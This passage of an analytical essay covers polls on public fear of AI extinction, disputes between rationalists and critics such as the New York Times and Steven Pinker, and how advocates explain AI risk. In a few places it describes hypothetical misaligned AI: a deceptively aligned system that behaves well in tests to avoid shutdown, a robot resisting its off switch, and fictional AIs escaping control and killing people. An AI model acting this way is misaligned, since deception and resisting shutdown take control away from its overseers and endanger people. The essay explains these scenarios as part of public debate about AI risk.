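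Each kind of question has a weakness. People asked for a probability may give one even if they have never thought about the matter, and O'Donovan and colleagues argue that such surveys hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. An open question shows what comes to mind unprompted, but people must decide for themselves whether what "most worries" them should be the most likely harm, the worst or the nearest.

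The result also depends on how the team drew up the categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, more than any single category. But nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about what people do with AI would still be well ahead if they were grouped too.

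A more ordinary problem is the low response. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invited people who started the survey. They analysed replies from 4.3% of those they invited, and nobody knows what the other 95,000 would have said. The answers also predate the events of 2026.

When pollsters ask people to rank their worries, few members of the public prioritize extinction from AI either. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out, which is about nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain's title says they "don't care", which is one explanation. They may also think they can't do anything about it, or have more immediate worries, such as paying rent. Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023, likewise found little worry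 about AI in everyday life.

AI researchers are on average more optimistic than the public about the balance of AI's benefits and harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, against 28% in an official survey of the British public. The two groups agreed on the three most common harms, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The researchers' greater optimism counts against the idea that the public would worry more if it knew more about AI. It is still compatible with the missing-steps view, because knowing how to train a model is different from knowing the argument for extinction, and most of the experts in Field's survey did not know that argument's main terms.

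One result even supports that view. Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. The second group was much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). People who don't expect artificial general intelligence to arrive have no reason to fear what it might do.

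Experts may also misjudge how often other people interact with AI. Nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed thought Americans did so several times a day or more, but only 27% of Americans said they did. This looks like the curse of knowledge, although Yam notes that people don't always realise when they are using AI, so part of the gap may come from the public underestimating its own use.

### Fearing AI and trusting the people who warn of it

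A person can be afraid of AI and still think badly of the people who warn about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, the overlap must be at least

73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

Nearly half of Americans, if not more, both distrust AI executives and share a fear that several of those executives have expressed. So distrust does not stop people from accepting what the executives say about the danger. It may even add to the fear, because a dangerous technology is more frightening when you don't trust the people who control it.

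However, the 74% is a poor measure of suspicion about the warnings, because Quinnipiac did not ask what people trusted the leaders to do. Someone could answer "none at all" because they think Dario Amodei talks about extinction to raise Anthropic's share price, or because they believe his warnings and distrust him for building the technology anyway.

No national poll seems to have asked what people think motivates AI safety researchers, as distinct from AI executives. CBS News (2026) came closest in May 2026, when it asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. The leading answers were gaining power and replacing workers, but the question was about promoting AI, not warning of its dangers. Two other surveys asked about trust, but not about why someone would warn of extinction. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a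 group that campaigns on AI risk, asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked whether people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

The autumn polls also don't seem to have asked whether people had heard of effective altruism or the rationalists. The answer would matter because people can't be suspicious of a movement they have never heard of.

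A pollster could ask about motives directly:

"Some researchers who work on AI safety say that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. How much does each of these explain why they say it: a lot, a little, not at all, or don't you know?"

- They believe it and want to prevent it
- They or their employers gain money or power from it
- They want attention
- They spend their time with people who all believe it

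Respondents should rate every reason, since a researcher can be sincere and also well paid for it. The pollster should shuffle the order of the reasons and ask half the sample about "heads of AI companies" instead of researchers. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. A separate question should ask whether the warning is true. When asking who has heard of effective altruism, the pollster could include an invented movement in the list, because some people claim to have heard of movements they don't know.

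### Who is suspicious?

The best-known accusations have come from a White House adviser, newspaper columnists and academics, so suspicion may be mostly a habit of people who follow the argument professionally. There are some signs of this. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), the technology site Futurism's article on Politico's poll, summarised the result as most Americans "buying" what AI leaders say about their technology, as if executives had sold the fear to the public. Interia reports that some commentators did not believe Coxon when he denied that his thread was marketing, and that Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, although 61% of his own voters saw at least a moderate risk.

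Ordinary Americans seem less inclined to suspect exaggeration. In the Pew results that Yam described, 21% thought people made AI out to be a bigger deal than it was, and 36% thought they made it out to be a smaller deal. But Pew asked about AI in general, not about extinction, and did so a year before Coxon's thread.

Suspicion would look concentrated among journalists and politicians even if it weren't, because they publish their opinions. A truck driver in Minnesota may also think AI safety researchers are frauds, but his opinion isn't on public record.

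There is even less evidence about heavy users of social media. The meme accounts that mock "doomers" are evidence that somebody wanted to reach these users, but not that the mockery worked. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and divided them by how often they used AI, but not by how often they used social media. AIPI found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Young adults spend more time on social media, so mockery there could have made them less concerned, but they also use AI more, which could have the same effect. Being unconcerned about AI is also different from being suspicious of the people who warn about it.

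Larger national polls would not show what journalists and politicians think, because a sample of 2,000 adults will contain hardly any of either. Pollsters would have to survey them separately. Their opinions could affect how millions of people hear about AI safety researchers without visibly changing the results of a poll of the public.

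## How defenders explain the community to outsiders

Several people, some of them members and others friendly visitors, have tried to explain to outsiders who the rationalists are, as opposed to whether they are right about AI. One attempt ended in a feud with a newspaper. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations on a random sample of the public, so the evidence about them is mostly how particular readers reacted.

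### Members introducing themselves

LessWrong's guide for new users is the closest thing the community has to an official introduction. The forum's lead administrator wrote it when interest in AI was bringing in many people who knew little about the forum. Much of it explains how to get a first contribution past the moderators, who set a higher bar for newcomers writing about AI. The administrator acknowledges that the forum is unusual and won't suit everyone.

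The guide reasonably argues that a forum about reasoning can expect some background knowledge, just as people at a mathematics conference assume that everyone there knows calculus. But people who have never studied calculus still know that it exists and that schools teach it. Few of them will have heard of "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", an idea LessWrong's members expect each other to know.

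One reader of a draft of the guide thought it sounded like advice on auditioning for a prestigious club, and found the published version much better. Another worried that newcomers would be confused, because the guide describes a forum about rationality but most of the new posts are about AI. A footnote partly explains this by listing, among Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for founding LessWrong, the hope that rationality would help people think about AI. A reader who already suspects that the forum exists to lead people to one conclusion may wonder why this honest admission is in a footnote.

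*How I'd Introduce LessWrong to an Outsider*, a post by an enthusiastic member, takes a more personal approach and is written for a trusting friend or relative. It opens with Yudkowsky, calls him "really, really smart", and then says that he founded MIRI, wrote a popular Harry Potter story about rationality, and knows a lot about AI and probability. It also calls the economist Robin Hanson "really, really smart". The post doesn't explain what rationality is until the third paragraph.

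The author then concedes almost everything a critic might say. LessWrong may seem "fringe-y and cult-y". Its members believe that doctors may one day revive frozen people and that computers will take over the world. They tend to be polyamorous and socially awkward, and to drink Soylent, a meal replacement. The author admits to not understanding the strange beliefs well enough to judge them, but thinks the members are probably right. The author also suggests that the friend might find the techniques useful even if the conclusions are wacky.

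The commenters were harsh and mostly right. One said that clever readers resent this kind of praise and want strong evidence for it, so the author might as well give the evidence and leave out the praise. The same commenter thought that arguing over the techniques would make a sceptic suspicious, because it shows that the speaker wants a particular conclusion but can't prove it. Praise for intelligence also comes too early if Fiske and Dupree are right about how people judge strangers, because the friend first wants to know whether these people mean well.

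Other commenters objected to the word "cult-y". One suspected that the author was answering an accusation the friend had never heard, and another compared the explanation to a Scientologist offering to explain why Scientology isn't a cult. Members of a cult and members of a harmless forum would both deny being in a cult, so the denial is nearly worthless as evidence. But the friend does learn from it that the question comes up often enough for members to have an answer ready.

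The author replied that many people start with that impression anyway, and that a warning does little harm to those who don't. The strength of this reply depends on how many listeners already know the accusation, which pollsters don't seem to have asked. The author also proposed user research to find out.

The post's main reassurance was that LessWrong teaches things "that academics all agree on". This is not quite true, because its list of teachings includes utilitarian ethics and "how quantum physics really works", and experts disagree about both. Yudkowsky was more modest in 2014, estimating that 60% of the Sequences was standard, 25% was available elsewhere to someone who looked hard, and 15% was original.

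A commenter who had tried for years to interest successful friends and relatives in rationality gave a less flattering reason for failing. These people already had methods, such as judging whom to trust by their standing and copying what worked for others, that had given them lives they liked. The commenter was in effect telling them to replace those methods with ones from people whose lives they didn't want. On this account, they understood the offer and sensibly refused it.

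The plainest of the alternatives in the comments is probably the best. It describes LessWrong as a place where people drawn to science and engineering debate mostly academic topics, with a strong preference for those between science fiction and what is feasible. A stranger learns from this that the forum is odd, without reading an apology for it or assurances about its members' character.

### A visitor's book

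An outsider can vouch for the community in a way that its members can't. For *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a book for general readers, the British science journalist Tom Chivers read the rationalists' writings and interviewed members of the community in California and Britain. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI may neither hate nor love you but can still use your atoms for something else. The book explains the argument about AI and describes the people who make it.

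Chivers starts his book with a remark that shows how strange the community can sound. Paul Crowley, a rationalist and software engineer, told him that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Crowley thought AI might kill them or make old age curable. Chivers lets the remark shock the reader as it shocked him, then spends much of the book working out why a sane and friendly man would say it. A member of the community writing the same book might have cut the remark or not noticed that it was shocking.

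Chivers devotes a chapter to the charge that the community is a cult. It appears in the part of his book on the community's "dark sides", which also covers its troubles with feminism and its contact with the far right. He takes the group houses, the polyamory and Yudkowsky's standing seriously as reasons for suspicion, but doesn't think they make the community a cult. In the next chapter, he argues that you can't find out whether AI is dangerous by psychoanalysing people.

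This order is better than the LessWrong post's because Chivers describes the people at length before he denies that they are a cult, so readers can check the denial against his description. His verdict is out of date in one respect, because the deaths that prosecutors have linked to the Zizians came after the book. Anyone writing that chapter now would have to address those deaths.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend of many rationalists, praised the book on his blog, and Peter McCluskey, a long-standing member of the community, found it sympathetic and simple enough for a broad audience. These reviews show that insiders recognised themselves in the book, which matters because a portrait its subjects reject is hard to trust, but they don't show how outsiders received it. The publisher later reissued the book as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, replacing a threatening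 title with a humorous one.

Outside reporters also lose credibility as they spend more time with the community. Late in the book, Chivers goes through one of the community's exercises for examining conflicting beliefs and becomes upset about his children. A suspicious reader could say that the rationalists had influenced him by then, much as they could discount Singal because he donates to effective altruism. A reporter who keeps enough distance to avoid this suspicion will probably understand the community less well.

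### The surname

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was for years one of the rationalists' favourite places to read and argue. He wrote it under his first and middle names. In June 2020, Cade Metz of the New York Times was preparing an article about the blog. According to Alexander, Metz told him the article would be mostly favourable and would include his surname.

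Alexander asked Metz to leave out his real name. He was a psychiatrist and didn't want patients who looked him up to find his opinions on other subjects. He had also received death threats, and said that hostile readers had tried to get him sacked. When Metz told him that naming people was the Times's policy, Alexander took the blog offline. He left only one post, in which he accused the paper of threatening his safety and asked readers to complain politely to an editor. Thousands of people, including Steven Pinker, signed a petition supporting him.

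The Times would not discuss an unpublished article, saying only that it tries to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can when it reports on influential people. This follows ordinary journalistic practice. Reporters name people so that readers can check who they are and what interests they have, and make exceptions mainly for those who would otherwise be in danger or unable to speak. Alexander's surname was also easy to find, so a reporter could honestly think that printing it would reveal very little.

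Someone who knew the blog could already find Alexander's surname with a little effort, but he cared about patients who knew only the surname. They were unlikely to find the blog, and an article in the Times would change that. The two sides may have misunderstood each other without either lying.

On many internet forums, publishing a pseudonymous writer's name is an attack, so Alexander's readers concluded that the Times was acting out of malice. Critics strengthened their case by pointing out that the paper had let other people keep their pseudonyms. To journalists, however, a man who deletes the evidence and tells his followers to email an editor appears to be trying to kill a story. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who covered the affair for the New Yorker, thought Alexander's readers had been quick to see a sinister pattern in it, despite their preoccupation with bias.

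In January 2021 Alexander published his surname himself and started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten. By then he had left his job and planned to open his own practice, so the disclosure would harm him less than it would have the previous June. Some people nevertheless took the disclosure as proof that he had never been in danger.

The Times ran its article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", three weeks later. It presented the blog as a window into the thinking of powerful people in technology and a place that gave some ugly views a hearing. The Times wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray and, in the same sentence, mentioned Murray's claims about race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty in that post, and that the sentence was written to suggest something else. His supporters saw the article as revenge. The article's defenders answered that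 the blog was influential and did tolerate such views, and that readers deserved to know.

The complaint about the sentence is fair, because a reader would assume that the agreement was about race. But the sentence doesn't show that the paper wanted revenge, since journalists often compress things badly without holding a grudge. The quarrel involved hardly any jargon and had very little to do with AI. Intelligent people on both sides still became convinced that the other side was acting in bad faith, because each considered its own rule about names to be common decency. Many rationalists have been wary of reporters ever since, and when they don't return a reporter's calls, the reporter will rely more on former members and critics.

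### Alexander and Pinker

Six years after signing the petition, Pinker argued publicly with Alexander. They had disagreed about AI for some time. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email discussion in which Pinker was struck mainly by the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model, while Alexander was struck by its abilities. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He wrote that they begin with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones.

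On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people feared AI only because they were male and that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated matter to two sides. He apologised for any accidental offence and called Alexander's integrity "inspiring". He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, but denied ever having called Alexander paranoid and wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

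Alexander had written about "us", meaning the rationalists, but Pinker's reply was only about Alexander. As a member of the community, Alexander took remarks about rationalists as remarks about himself and his friends. Pinker admires Alexander and could truthfully say that he had never insulted him. Pinker's 2023 complaint falls somewhere in between, since it criticises how a group reasons without questioning anyone's honesty. His letter doesn't suggest that Alexander is selling something, either. Pinker is one of the best-known critics of the warnings about AI, but he evidently thinks that Alexander, at least, is sincere about them.

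According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site summarising a report by The Decoder, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He found it ironic that many of the people driving that race came from the community that had warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

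Pinker objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to machines, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied in an open letter of his own that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He wrote that his argument needed nothing more complicated than this.

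It is a very good opening for a stranger, who can follow it without learning any new terms and may have noticed the improvement personally. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, though, because scores of 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 100, rise forever without reaching 101. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a good reason to expect it to level off just below human level. He supports this by recalling earlier predictions that failed. In 2022, for instance, Gary Marcus had noticed that models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added a third to the two already there, but GPT-4 could.

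Pinker and Alexander both use comparisons that need no background knowledge. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania quotes Pinker's comparison of general intelligence to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may on average be better fencers too, but in Pinker's view this doesn't explain how bodies work, and a "superathlete" extrapolated from the scores is a fantasy. Alexander borrows from a 2017 spoof paper the mock argument that machines could never be bigger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is long but not tall, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The example shows that a vague word can support an obvious comparison, but it doesn't address Pinker's doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence.

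The shortened argument also leaves out most of the case for extinction. Someone could accept it and still ask why a more intelligent machine would want to hurt anybody, a question that takes up most of the longer versions. Alexander could reasonably leave this out of the letter because he was answering only the first of four objections, but the omission would be a problem for anyone who used those three sentences as a complete explanation.

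Readers of the letter have to get through the jokes before they reach any of this. Alexander describes podcasters so eager to host the debate that they rent a lot near Pinker's house and blare the challenge through a loudspeaker. He says he proposed a debate only because California law forbids him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagines reading it aloud to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watching him squirm.

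Regular readers know this tone and will probably take it as affection mixed with real annoyance. They may also know that Pinker made the duelling joke first, when he wrote that he would fire his pistol into the ground. A stranger who starts with Alexander's letter sees a man who thinks AI may well kill everyone but is fantasising about humiliating a professor. The stranger may conclude that he isn't really frightened, or that he has a grudge. Alexander even says that he didn't propose the debate to seek truth, which is startling from a rationalist if you miss the tone. His anger is some evidence that he is sincere, since people rarely get this upset over a sales pitch, but he could have made his argument about GPT-9 without it.

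Pinker replied on 23 November with an essay that his publisher estimates takes 52 minutes to read. It opens with "Really? Really?" and a long quotation from "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the quoted scene, an AI that needs room for its factories infects almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones then kill the survivors. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, adds that 2027 was only about six weeks away. The forecasters had called 2027 the single most likely year, but their median was somewhat later and the scene takes place in mid-2030. A hurried reader could easily think that Alexander expected to die before the new year.

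Alexander's letter starts with chatbots everybody has used, while Pinker's reply starts with the drones. Both are fair descriptions of what Alexander has written. A defender who leaves out the strangest material can hold an outsider's attention longer, but can't control who brings it up later. Chivers avoided that problem by putting Crowley's remark about his children at the start.

Pinker had refused a debate because he disliked the spectacle. Soon afterward, the blogger Robbins (2026) published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice that awards points to each man. Robbins sensibly observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They disagree more than that suggests, since Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

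## How advocates explain the argument, and what message tests found

Advocates have long disagreed about how much to risk sounding strange when they explain the danger of AI. Some would begin with harms that listeners already recognise. Others think this wins support for the wrong policies and gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious once they notice the tactic.

### Sounding less strange

People take a claim less seriously when it sounds absurd, even if the evidence for it is good. In one online discussion, an effective altruist therefore suggested that colleagues stop opening with the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They could instead describe a more general failure, in which an AI does what someone asked but in a way nobody wanted. Software already fails in this way, and extinction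 is the extreme case. Another advocate noticed that opening with superintelligence turned the conversation into an argument about whether a machine could be smarter than the listener, which made people defensive.

The main objection is that people who accept only the milder claim have no reason to support the measures the stronger one requires. Someone who worries about the software that chooses what social media users see could ask for a switch to show posts in date order instead. That is a sensible request, but such a switch would do almost nothing about an AI that can outwit whoever controls it.

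Defenders of the softer opening reply that some of these people will later accept the stronger claim, and would have stopped listening if they had heard it first. Suppose the stronger claim persuades 30 out of 1,000 listeners and the softer one persuades 300. The softer opening then wins more people over to the stronger claim only if more than one in ten of those 300 later accept it. Nobody in the discussion had figures for this.

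A different objection is that a speaker who talks mostly about social media leaves the audience thinking that this is what worries the movement, when many of its members are terrified of something else. One participant proposed a rule against telling people things you expect to leave them with a less accurate picture. The person who made the original suggestion agreed that advocates must be careful not to mislead.

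Advocates could do more damage by hiding their main reason than by sounding odd. Someone who goes to a meeting about chatbots in schools and later learns that the organisers expect human extinction will reasonably wonder what else they left out. But a speaker can build up to the main reason without hiding it, by starting with a chatbot that misleads its users and explaining a few minutes later why the same fault in a much more capable system could be deadly.

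Advocates can also slip into the milder claim when someone challenges them. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, defended its position that powerful AI would be extremely hard to make safe. A critic found this reasonable but pointed out that MIRI had just published a book making a much narrower claim, that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The critic called this a "motte-and-bailey", which means retreating to an easily defended claim when challenged and returning to the bold one afterwards. Sabien answered that he believed both claims and saw no conflict between them. The claims are compatible, but evidence that AI is hard to make safe isn't enough to show that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

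MIRI prefers to say the alarming thing first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observes that MIRI and its more moderate colleagues both say what they honestly believe, and that each side thinks its own message is also better publicity. The moderates want to keep academics and officials listening, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested phrases. Announcing the book in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares hoped that if public figures started talking about the danger, it would stop feeling like something to discuss "in hushed tones". He has a point, since an idea, good or bad, sounds less odd when more people say it.

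### One sentence, rewritten

An advocate can avoid the whole dispute by changing the words and keeping the claim. This is difficult. One participant in the online discussion guessed that only about 50 people in the world could do it well for AI risk. Here is an invented sentence that a regular reader of LessWrong would follow easily:

"Without a solution to alignment, instrumental convergence makes a deceptively aligned superintelligence the default outcome, so on short timelines my p(doom) is 60%."

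"Timelines" are estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive, and a "deceptively aligned" system behaves well only to stop its makers from correcting it. A version for a general reader might be:

"Companies train AI by rewarding good behaviour, but they can't reliably choose what a system aims for or check its aim afterwards. A system with the wrong aim could behave well in tests, because its makers would otherwise change it or switch it off. If it became much more capable than people, it would have a reason to stop them from interfering, and they might be unable to prevent that. If companies build such a system within ten years, I think it will probably kill everyone or take control from us for good."

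| Original words | Gain in the new version | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "alignment" | States what nobody can yet do | A term the reader could look up |
| "instrumental convergence" | Gives the system's reason for resisting people | The claim that almost any aim would supply this reason, and a reason to gather resources |
| "deceptively aligned" | Describes the behaviour and the reason for it | Very little, though "aim" may suggest a conscious plan |
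| "the default outcome" | None | The claim that this will happen unless someone prevents it, since "could" is weaker |
| "short timelines" | Gives a number of years | The original's vagueness, which may have covered three years as well as ten |
| "p(doom) is 60%" | Says what "doom" means | The number, since "probably" might mean 51% or 95% |

Some of the losses are easy to fix. The "60%" can go back in, because general readers understand it, and "could behave well" can become "will behave well unless someone finds a way to prevent this". But restoring the claim about almost any aim would take another sentence or two, and the new version is already four times as long as the old one.

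The plain version also makes the argument easier to challenge. Readers can now ask why the wrong aim would be bad enough to kill people, a question that two technical terms obscured in the original. Readers who see which step looks weak can discuss that step instead of the advocate's motives.

### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, had 256 pages to supply the missing steps in the argument. It was the centre of MIRI's work that year. MIRI (2025) says the charity concentrated on technical research until about 2022 and then turned to raising the alarm. The book had about 5,000 advance orders at one point before publication. It reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists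 seven translations by the end of June 2026, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese.

The authors replace much of their old vocabulary with parables. In one, gods compete by designing species, and an ape-god announces that it is about to win. The others object that its creature has no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god can't see where in the creature's body the rocket fuel will come from. Readers know that humans won, so they can accept that intelligence beats other advantages without a definition of intelligence.

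The book focuses mostly on why an AI would end up with the wrong goals. The authors reuse MIRI's comparison with evolution, this time citing people who join monasteries or use contraception instead of having children. They then imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat with it all day. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the human ones. In another, it prefers meaningless strings of text to conversation.

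A parable can clarify a claim without giving evidence for it. The redwood-god was wrong about apes, but this doesn't show that people who doubt superintelligence are wrong about AI. Mink may also put off the same listeners as the paperclip maximizer did, though Mink has the advantage of starting from a product most of them have used.

Other insiders disagree about whether the book explains the right steps. Alexander thought it was remarkably good on goals, but wondered whether that was the step most people doubted. Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, makes a more serious complaint in *More Was Possible*. She thinks the book hardly defends "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. By her count, the concept gets two sentences in the introduction. If AI improves gradually, people may have several chances to catch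 a dangerous system and learn from it. Collier therefore thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one try makes sense only if the jump is sudden. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on fast takeoff.

She advises newcomers who want the real argument to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, though she admits they are long and can be off-putting. If she is right, the readable version of the argument has a gap in it, and few people will finish the complete version.

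The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from its makers, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Alexander found it too dramatic, because each twist gives readers another chance to say it sounds crazy. Details make a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told, and a reader who finds the virus implausible may reject the rest of the argument too.

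Alexander also suspects that the steps in the argument aren't the main obstacle. People hear about many possible disasters, such as collapsing sperm counts or dying bees, that would change everything if they were real. Few can judge these claims for themselves, so people carry on while they wait for firmer evidence, as Alexander admits he does. Someone could follow the whole case about AI and still respond the same way. On this view, advocates need to explain why AI deserves an exception to a habit that has spared people a good deal of panic.

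Reviewers disagreed about Yudkowsky and Soares as much as about their argument. Adam Becker, who compares Silicon Valley's hopes for AI to a religion, wrote in the Atlantic that they were earnest and "not grifters", just wrong. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, which is the familiar complaint about a closed subculture. In these remarks, neither reviewer accused the two of greed. David Shariatmadari, in the Guardian, found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept.

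Yudkowsky's earlier fiction was more successful. Hundreds of thousands of people read his Harry Potter story, and Alexander still meets MIT students who admit in private that it led them to AI safety. But a story that appeals to science students may not persuade other people, such as their parents.

### Videos and a film

Rob Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for years, usually explains one step at a time. In a well-known example, a robot fetching a cup of tea is about to crush a baby. Its owner reaches for the off switch and the robot fights back, because it can't fetch tea if it is off. Viewers get the central point of instrumental convergence without having to learn the term. AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours started in 2025, tells longer stories. Its retelling of the forecast "AI 2027" drew millions of views, but a story's viewers have to accept many steps at once.

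Audience size depends heavily on whose channel carries the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid another YouTuber to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that people get much of their information from such creators. But viewers who dislike paid persuasion may come to distrust the presenter as well as the sponsor.

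View counts are a poor guide to what a sponsor's money achieves. Suppose a sponsor pays $100,000 for a video with 1.6 million views. If 1% of those viewers could afterwards explain why an AI might resist being switched off, the sponsor has paid about $6 for each of them. If only 0.01% could, the cost is $625 each. The $100,000 and both percentages are invented, but any estimate of cost-effectiveness needs a figure for how many viewers understood the argument.

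*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, follows Daniel Roher, one of its directors, as he tries to find out what is going on with AI while he and his wife are expecting a baby. He starts out not knowing the steps of the argument, so the audience can learn them along with him, and viewers can easily see why an expectant father would want to know. He interviews people with a wide range of views, including Yudkowsky. MIRI (2026) notes that two of its staff appear in the film but that it had no part in the production. This gives Roher some of the independence that Chivers had when he wrote about the rationalists. Because the film includes so many people, none of them has long to make an argument.

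### Eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of what advocates should say. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to their local representative.

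Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

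Each message appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message that participants picked as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times would have scored about −0.11.

Jobs came first and children second, and the three messages about children did almost equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People tended to find inequality, mental health and existential risk the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

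Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it only compares messages with one another. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst" message, so the scores must average about zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition. The three messages per theme are also a small sample of what could be said about it. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero.

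The test measured what people thought would move them to act, not whether they acted, believed the messages, or trusted whoever might send them. People don't always predict their own behaviour well, and the team's focus groups give a specific reason to doubt these predictions. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore be a rather weak way to get people to write to a legislator.

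The researchers suggest three reasons existential risk tested poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Steps missing from the argument would explain the ranking equally well. Readers already know how a machine could take someone's job, but a message of about one sentence is too short to explain how one could kill everybody.

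They also have a plan for connecting near harms to distant ones. They argue that public anger over a child's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that governments could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy became "the environment". They admit that the plan might not work and that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots.

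This strategy builds a campaign on the softer opening from the advocates' dispute. Although the researchers published it openly, a suspicious reader could quote the paper as proof that campaigners talk about children in order to get rules about extinction. Campaigners could best protect themselves by saying openly that they also seek rules about extinction, and by wanting the rules about children for their own sake.

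### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard, followed by 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and 13 minutes of questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event.

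The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
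| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
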